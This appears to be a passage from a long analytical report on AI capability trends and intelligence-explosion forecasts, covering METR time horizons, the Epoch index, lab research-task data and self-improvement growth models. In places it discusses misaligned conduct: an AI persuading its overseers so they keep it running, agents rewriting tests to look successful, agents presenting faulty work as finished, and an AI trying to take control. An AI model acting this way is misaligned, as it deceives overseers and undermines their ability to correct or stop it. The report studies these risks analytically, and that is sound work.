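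The experiments also gave each person only one persuader. In an election, both sides can use AI, and people also hear from friends and newspapers. The two sides' AIs may largely cancel each other out, unless the same company supplies both. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such a company could tilt the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It would not have to predict how any particular voter would behave.

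An AI with its own aims might need to persuade only the few people who test it and decide whether to keep it running, not a whole population. Their job requires them to read its answers attentively every working day. But they also know that it may be trying to mislead them, and they can check its claims with other tools and compare notes with colleagues. The participants in the persuasion experiments had none of these protections, so the results cannot show how well such overseers would resist.

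## What do measured capability trends show?

Some people who expect superintelligence say that nobody needs to imagine it, because researchers can measure what AI systems do, and the results have risen steadily and kept rising past human level. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic of his scepticism who makes this case. The critic cites several measures that show exponential growth and concludes that "extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines".

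*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) explained why human ability no longer looks like a barrier for AI. Until about 2015, AI did badly at simple things that people did easily, such as recognising an object in a picture or writing down spoken words. AI systems then matched people on the standard tests of these skills. Test-writers moved on to science questions that take an expert hours to answer, even with Google, and AI systems soon caught up on many of those. Karnofsky doubted that this was a quirk of the tests, because practical use of AI was growing quickly at the same time.

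This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at human level, but most tests would not reveal a ceiling slightly above it, because a system that answers every question correctly scores 100% no matter how much more it knows. Two newer measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have no maximum score.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

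1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, since √(2 × 8) = 4.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR corrects their scores.
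4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The 50% horizon is h, because p is ½ when t equals h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures make b about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

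A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker.

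*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series, measured on a larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. On those tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about three hours.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
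| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every four to five months on average. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### The November 2026 update

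On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. The table's figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months from 2019 to 2025.

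The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, though. METR rated the best recent attempts, by models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

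One likely cause is the way companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the result, as with code or arithmetic. It is harder to use when nobody can say for years whether a research direction was a good choice.

There are too few judgment tasks to show a trend. Matt Putz of METR said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", so the steepest line on METR's chart is for the tasks that are easiest to score.

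### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI gives each model a single score by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. A good result on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than the same result on an easy one. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

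Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Points on this scale track time horizons, though they are not units of intelligence. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. These estimates agree well with METR's own figure, but they don't independently confirm it, because both measures depend mostly on tidy tasks with answers a computer can mark.

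Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but an index that combines them can hide a weakness. A model may gain points from mathematics and programming while its judgment hardly improves.

### From two days to a month

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings it needs is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

This takes about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 24 at the older rate of seven months. Counted from Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, these rates imply that an AI would complete half of such month-long tasks between spring 2027 and spring 2028. An earlier post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, projected the same milestone by the end of 2027, using a doubling time of four months.

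Requiring higher reliability makes the date later. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. Reaching 167 hours would take 5.4 doublings, or about 19 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one.

The starting point is very uncertain. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 16 hours to 167.

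The task length at which Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 50% was hard to estimate, mainly because there were too few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR had 19 software tasks that it expected to take a human more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves nearly every task, there are hardly any failures to fit the curve to, and the 50% point could be almost anywhere beyond the longest task.

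The human completion times are uncertain too. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. Most of the completion times in the November set are also estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

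A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. An error in the doubling time would matter far more over several years.

Cheating could raise the scores. An agent that rewrites the test its code has to pass will look successful without doing the work. METR checks for this, but reviewers may miss more cheating when an agent has done a week's worth of work, because they have more to read.

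*METR Time Horizons* argued that the rapid growth came from companies using much more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already took up a large share of that power. The November update shows no slowdown yet.

Other arguments suggest that horizons could grow even faster. An AI as generally capable as a person would typically succeed at tasks of any length that a person could complete, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. METR (2026) considers this a good argument, but says there is little evidence about how sharply growth would accelerate, and forecasts depend heavily on that.

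Very long tasks may also be easier to divide than short ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that would take one person a year can usually be split into smaller pieces. If an AI could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, a team of copies might finish projects of almost any size, with some copies acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months.

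METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two of six AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Agents achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets up to about $3,300, and some models did not do so on any budget. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

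### Real work inside the companies

Measuring performance on METR's tasks perfectly would not show how well those tasks represent ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they hardly represent it, and that METR timed too few people, mostly from its own network. METR agrees that its tasks are less messy than real ones. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when an automated test scores it.

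OpenAI has measured real work directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that agents completed without help:

- On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.
- On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.
- By kind of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring the training of new models and 35% of tasks in launching it, but only 25% of tasks in writing the software that runs finished models.

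OpenAI warned that some of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). This could distort the trend in either direction, because researchers will choose easier tasks for agents as they learn what agents are good at, but may try harder ones as they come to trust them. The agents are still clearly useful. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

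From these figures and similar ones from Google, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap was expected, because METR's times come from people new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap, at least another factor of three or four, probably reflects the messiness of real work.

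A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap at 80% reliability is widening.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The two groups of tasks have typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of each range's limits. A curve of METR's kind through the two success rates for each month gives these results:

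- The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months.
- The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

The second figure hardly changes because the longer tasks improved more than the shorter ones, which flattens the curve. The curve is fitted to only two points, and 16-minute tasks lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's conclusion depends a good deal on the success rate he chose. At 50% reliability, AI performance on real work appears to be improving almost as fast as on METR's tasks, though from a much lower starting point. At 80%, it appears to be improving far more slowly.

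The success rate that matters depends on the work. An agent that fails half the time can save hours if someone can spot a failure in a minute and try again. It is much less useful when a mistake stays hidden for weeks. OpenAI's agents often present faulty work as finished, and people then have to correct it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

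Naam's figures show that a model with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks cannot replace a researcher for a week. They do not show that progress has stopped, and Naam calls present capabilities impressive. The company data also leave out Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has published much less and had the most important evidence removed from METR's November report on the company's progress.

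### The mathematics results

The strongest evidence against a ceiling at human level comes from mathematics, where AI has helped to solve problems that no human had solved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for a moving fluid always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Both are Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

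Claimed proofs of famous conjectures often contain mistakes, so verification matters more than the announcement. Williams describes the Navier–Stokes result as a computer-checked proof that "appears to have solved" the problem, and reports that the Riemann proof has now passed independent verification. The community behind Lean published that check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a small, well-tested program can confirm every step.

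The first Lean version of the Riemann proof was 17.4 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. To trust the result, people have to confirm that the statement Lean proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to read the whole proof. The statement is short enough for mathematicians to examine closely. The prize rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years, so the institute could not yet have paid for either result.

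In September, before the Riemann announcement, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued that experts found the summer's mathematical results less original than they looked. Even a proof built entirely from known techniques would show an ability that people had lacked in practice, if nobody had managed to combine those techniques before.

These results count against Pinker's expectation that machines would not outdo people at open-ended thought, but they don't show that machines have closed the gap in judgment that METR found. Answers are easier to check in mathematics than in any other subject, and a machine can try an enormous number of approaches. Alpöge also worked on the Riemann proof himself, so it doesn't show exactly what Claude could have done alone.

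### Who has forecast AI well?

Sceptics have often set their expectations too low. Pinker underestimated larger language models, and most forecasters underestimated recent progress. Superforecasters also gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, though that forecast proves little by itself, since about one in 43 events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% will happen.

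Even people who work on the subject have underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's middle estimate for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote that her forecast already seemed much too low and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

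The working week that METR reported in November is about 40 hours, which is near the top of Cotra's first range and well short of her second guess. The new measurement uses different tasks, and six weeks of the year remained, but Cotra may have been too cautious in January and then corrected too far.

Optimists have overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That month, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than in the past, but without the large jumps he had considered possible.

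One curve in *AI 2027* projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against that curve and couldn't see how any model would improve on it eightfold before the year ended. A few months into 2026, METR measured a four-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. The curve was too steep, but it was off by only months, which fits the grades Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the scenario as a whole.

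This record supports giving the trend more weight than a feeling that it must soon stop when forecasting AI benchmark results a year ahead. There is much less of a track record for forecasts of what AI will do in real offices, and none for forecasts of superintelligence.

### Power over people

None of these measures shows how much power over people an AI could gain. METR's tasks involve no competition, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or carry a severe penalty for a mistake. If an AI tried to take control, people would try to stop it, it would need money and computers that others own, and one careless step could expose it. A longer time horizon might help with the planning, but nobody has measured how much an AI's success rate falls when others work against it.

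The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to measuring an AI's influence over people, but nobody has a series of comparable results that could show a trend. An AI's score on software tasks could therefore double many times without anyone knowing whether its influence had changed.

Williams thinks the trends have changed what reasonable people can dispute. He divides the case for superintelligence into three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. Williams argues that the best objections affect only the speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful,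 and the world may change more gradually.

The measurements support Williams on direction, at least for tasks with answers that someone can check. But a very large difference in scale matters as much as a difference in direction. AI that writes most software and AI that governs people would both continue the same trend, yet someone can be sure of the first and think the second very unlikely. Williams accepts this kind of doubt but considers none of the objections decisive, so he thinks governments should take seriously the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

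## Would AI that improves AI bring a sudden take-off?

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but he had no way to test this. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them, so researchers can begin to measure the loop he described. They have to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether each speed-up leads to another. Even if each one does, the process could take many years.

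### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
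2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, before too long. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build more intelligent ones, such as a war or a decision not to build them. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so even if his argument is sound, it doesn't establish a sudden take-off.

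For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer. Evolution, an unthinking process, also produced human intelligence, which suggests that engineers can produce it too.

The second premise relies on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the method to produce geniuses. Training a language model is a better candidate, since companies have repeatedly built more capable models by using more data and computing power.

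The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, his claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers and can therefore build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 such rounds, the latest machine is about 11 times as intelligent as the original makers. But if the thesis is false, each improvement could be only half as large as the last (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), and the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

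### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines have a general intelligence and that it may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that intelligence will keep growing fast through a thousandfold rise or more. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubles every two years, it takes 20 years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence.

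His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more people and money. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold over that period.

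*Summary*, Harris's short account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, gives Thorstad's other reasons. AI progress needs many components, and one that is hard to improve can hold back the rest. Chips also run into physical and financial limits. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

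Thorstad also questions the evidence for fast growth. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet he could design a computer, while the average person could design hardly anything important. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point, but the argument works only if it holds at every step. Intelligence also differs from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computer.

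He finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe rapid improvement without giving evidence that it will happen. Design effort also rose steeply while computers doubled in capacity every 18 months, but Bostrom believed it had been roughly constant and concluded that more effort would make computers improve faster.

Defenders of the idea can answer some of this. Economists who model self-improvement already assume that ideas get harder to find, and ask how much harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) measure this by the returns to research effort, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the effort spent on it. These returns are high in Thorstad's own example. Effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings, while hardware that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times in 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of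 capacity. If chips had done the research themselves, so that twice the capacity meant twice the effort, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Real chips needed human engineers and new factories, so progress did not accelerate in this way.

Whether the gains in chess are linear also depends on the unit. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds.

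Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is harder to answer. A single comparison between two people cannot show that proportionality holds all the way from human level to AI++. Thorstad is also right that predicting a take-off lasting days or weeks requires much more evidence than predicting some acceleration.

### How a loop can speed up slowly

The usual model of self-improvement starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers adapt it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work it gets out of a given computer. The speed of improvement is

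dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ is the return to extra research effort, which is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Once AI can do the research as well as people, the labour is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Putting L = C × A into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

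g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if λ/β, the return to research effort in this model, is above one.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers supply twice as much labour, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^0.6, or 1.52. But the next ideas are harder to find, which multiplies the speed by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. Together, these effects multiply the speed by 1.07, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take about 7.5 years and make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

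With λ still at 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months, other values of β give these results:

| β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.76 times as long | 1 month | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | equally long | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times as long | 42 months | 20 years |

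A loop can therefore accelerate without a sudden take-off. With returns of 1.2, the thousandfold gain arrives only two and a half years earlier than it would without acceleration. In the more alarming first row, the early doublings still take most of a year each, but by the end they take a month, so people could live through several years of manageable progress and then have very little time to react.

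Ord points out that A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A thousandfold rise in A means the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers. He calls this a labour explosion, and regards it as a lower bound because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But Ernest Davis suspected that speeding up a mediocre scientist would achieve little. If the same is true of adding a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher, the model overestimates the gain.

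### Why nothing reaches infinity

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 years in total. At that point the formula gives infinite efficiency, a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Ord gives the general condition. If the software improves at a speed f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding these up gives the time needed to climb from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

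t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total time for all the doublings of A is finite, A reaches infinity at a definite date. When the growth rate f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so all the doublings together take one unit. When f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so the total is infinite and growth is exponential.

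Ord shows that growth can also fall between these cases. If f(A) = A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite, though it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. The usual models exclude this possibility because f(A) in them is a power of A, and any power above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time.

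No physical process can follow such a curve to the end. In the 15-year example, the hundredth doubling would take about nine hours, and the two-hundredth about half a minute. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI will become infinitely capable. Modellers expect something to intervene first, such as a limit on how efficient software can be.

Thorstad gives the precedent of Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the human population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Birth rates fell from the 1960s onwards, so only a little over eight billion people were alive when that date passed. However, the hyperbola had fitted a long stretch of history quite well. Ord likewise defends such models, arguing that a model that fails near the end may still be right about a very large rise before that.

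He thinks the most neglected limit is generation time, which is how long researchers take to find an improvement, train a new AI system, test it and put it to work on the next improvement. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, so the total gain in a year is finite even if each gain is larger than the last. But if generation time shrinks towards zero, even constant gains can add up to infinity in a finite time. An AI that gained one point per generation, in generations lasting 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on, would have infinitely many points after two years.

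*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also studies this delay. It defines a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares how much a small gain in AI adds to later research with how much harder it makes further progress. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above one and fade if it is below one. But with R at 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, no matter how many researchers or chips a company adds.

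A take-off with ten doublings in a week would need one every 17 hours. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is very quick, but the models were still weeks apart. A take-off within days would have to come from improvements that need no new training run, such as better software for running an existing model. Nobody has shown that such improvements could continue through ten doublings.

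Burtsev also finds that several companies can form a loop together even when none of them has one alone. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further gain there and, through shared tools, published papers or staff who change jobs, 0.5 of a gain at its rival. Each company's own figure is below one, but the combined figure is 1.1, so progress accelerates across the industry. This looks more like Hanson's gradual process than Yudkowsky's single project that leaves everyone else behind.

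### Computing power as a bottleneck

The growth model assumes that more AI labour always helps. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a self-improving program can't create chips by thinking. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power for experiments (K) and labour (L) matter equally, the total research effort is

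F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and labour then increases a hundredfold with no added computers. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold, because clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1.98, and no amount of labour would take it past 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. Their two methods gave opposite answers. When they counted computing power itself, σ was 2.58, which would mean labour could readily replace computing power. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable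 from zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and their data are too weak to settle it. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

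If σ is below one, an explosion from software alone requires ideas to get easier to find as the technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. AI could get around this requirement if it became better than people at estimating, from a test on a small model, how an idea would work on a large one. Researchers often make such estimates, and better ones would let AI learn more from the same computers.

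In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) studies a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI can't do at all. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

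He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Progress in one cannot make up for a lack of progress in the other. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. With his figure for how far tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise research capacity about sixfold at most, while on 90% of them it could raise capacity more than 360-fold. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed number of computers has to be shared among them, leaving less computing power for each.

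Tadepalli calculates how many times the efficiency of AI labour doubles, and how many times the ceiling imposed by the human tasks doubles, when total research effort doubles. Both of these returns must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating with fixed computers and a fixed human staff. Using METR's time horizons and other data, he estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, 49% of runs produced an explosion.

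That 49% covers any self-sustaining acceleration, however gentle, which is how Tadepalli defines a "software intelligence explosion", so it is not a forecast of superintelligence. At the central estimate of 1.07, each doubling of total research effort would eventually raise the technology's growth rate by only about 5%. His model also leaves out the limits on experiments that Whitfill and Wu studied, and including them could only make an explosion less likely. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how quickly AI software is becoming more efficient, since existing estimates differ about tenfold. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of runs in the fifth with the fastest.

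### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on a real loop of AI improving AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed around 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

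METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train new models did not explain the speed-up.

The result depends partly on which models someone includes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could think Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes visible when the unreleased models are included. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies'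 models. "Twice as fast" also means twice as many points a year, on a scale whose points may not represent equal amounts of ability.

If Anthropic's progress was twice as fast and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). METR thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

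In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but self-reports are still unreliable.

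If the figure of 12 were true for the whole company, a 12-fold rise in labour would have produced only a 1.7-fold rise in progress. In the growth model, 12^λ = 1.7 gives a λ of about 0.2, a third of the value in the worked example. Acceleration would then require β below about 0.2. So either the employees exaggerate, or something other than labour already limits the research.

METR looked for such a limit in algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived. Still, if experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, the limit should soon become apparent.

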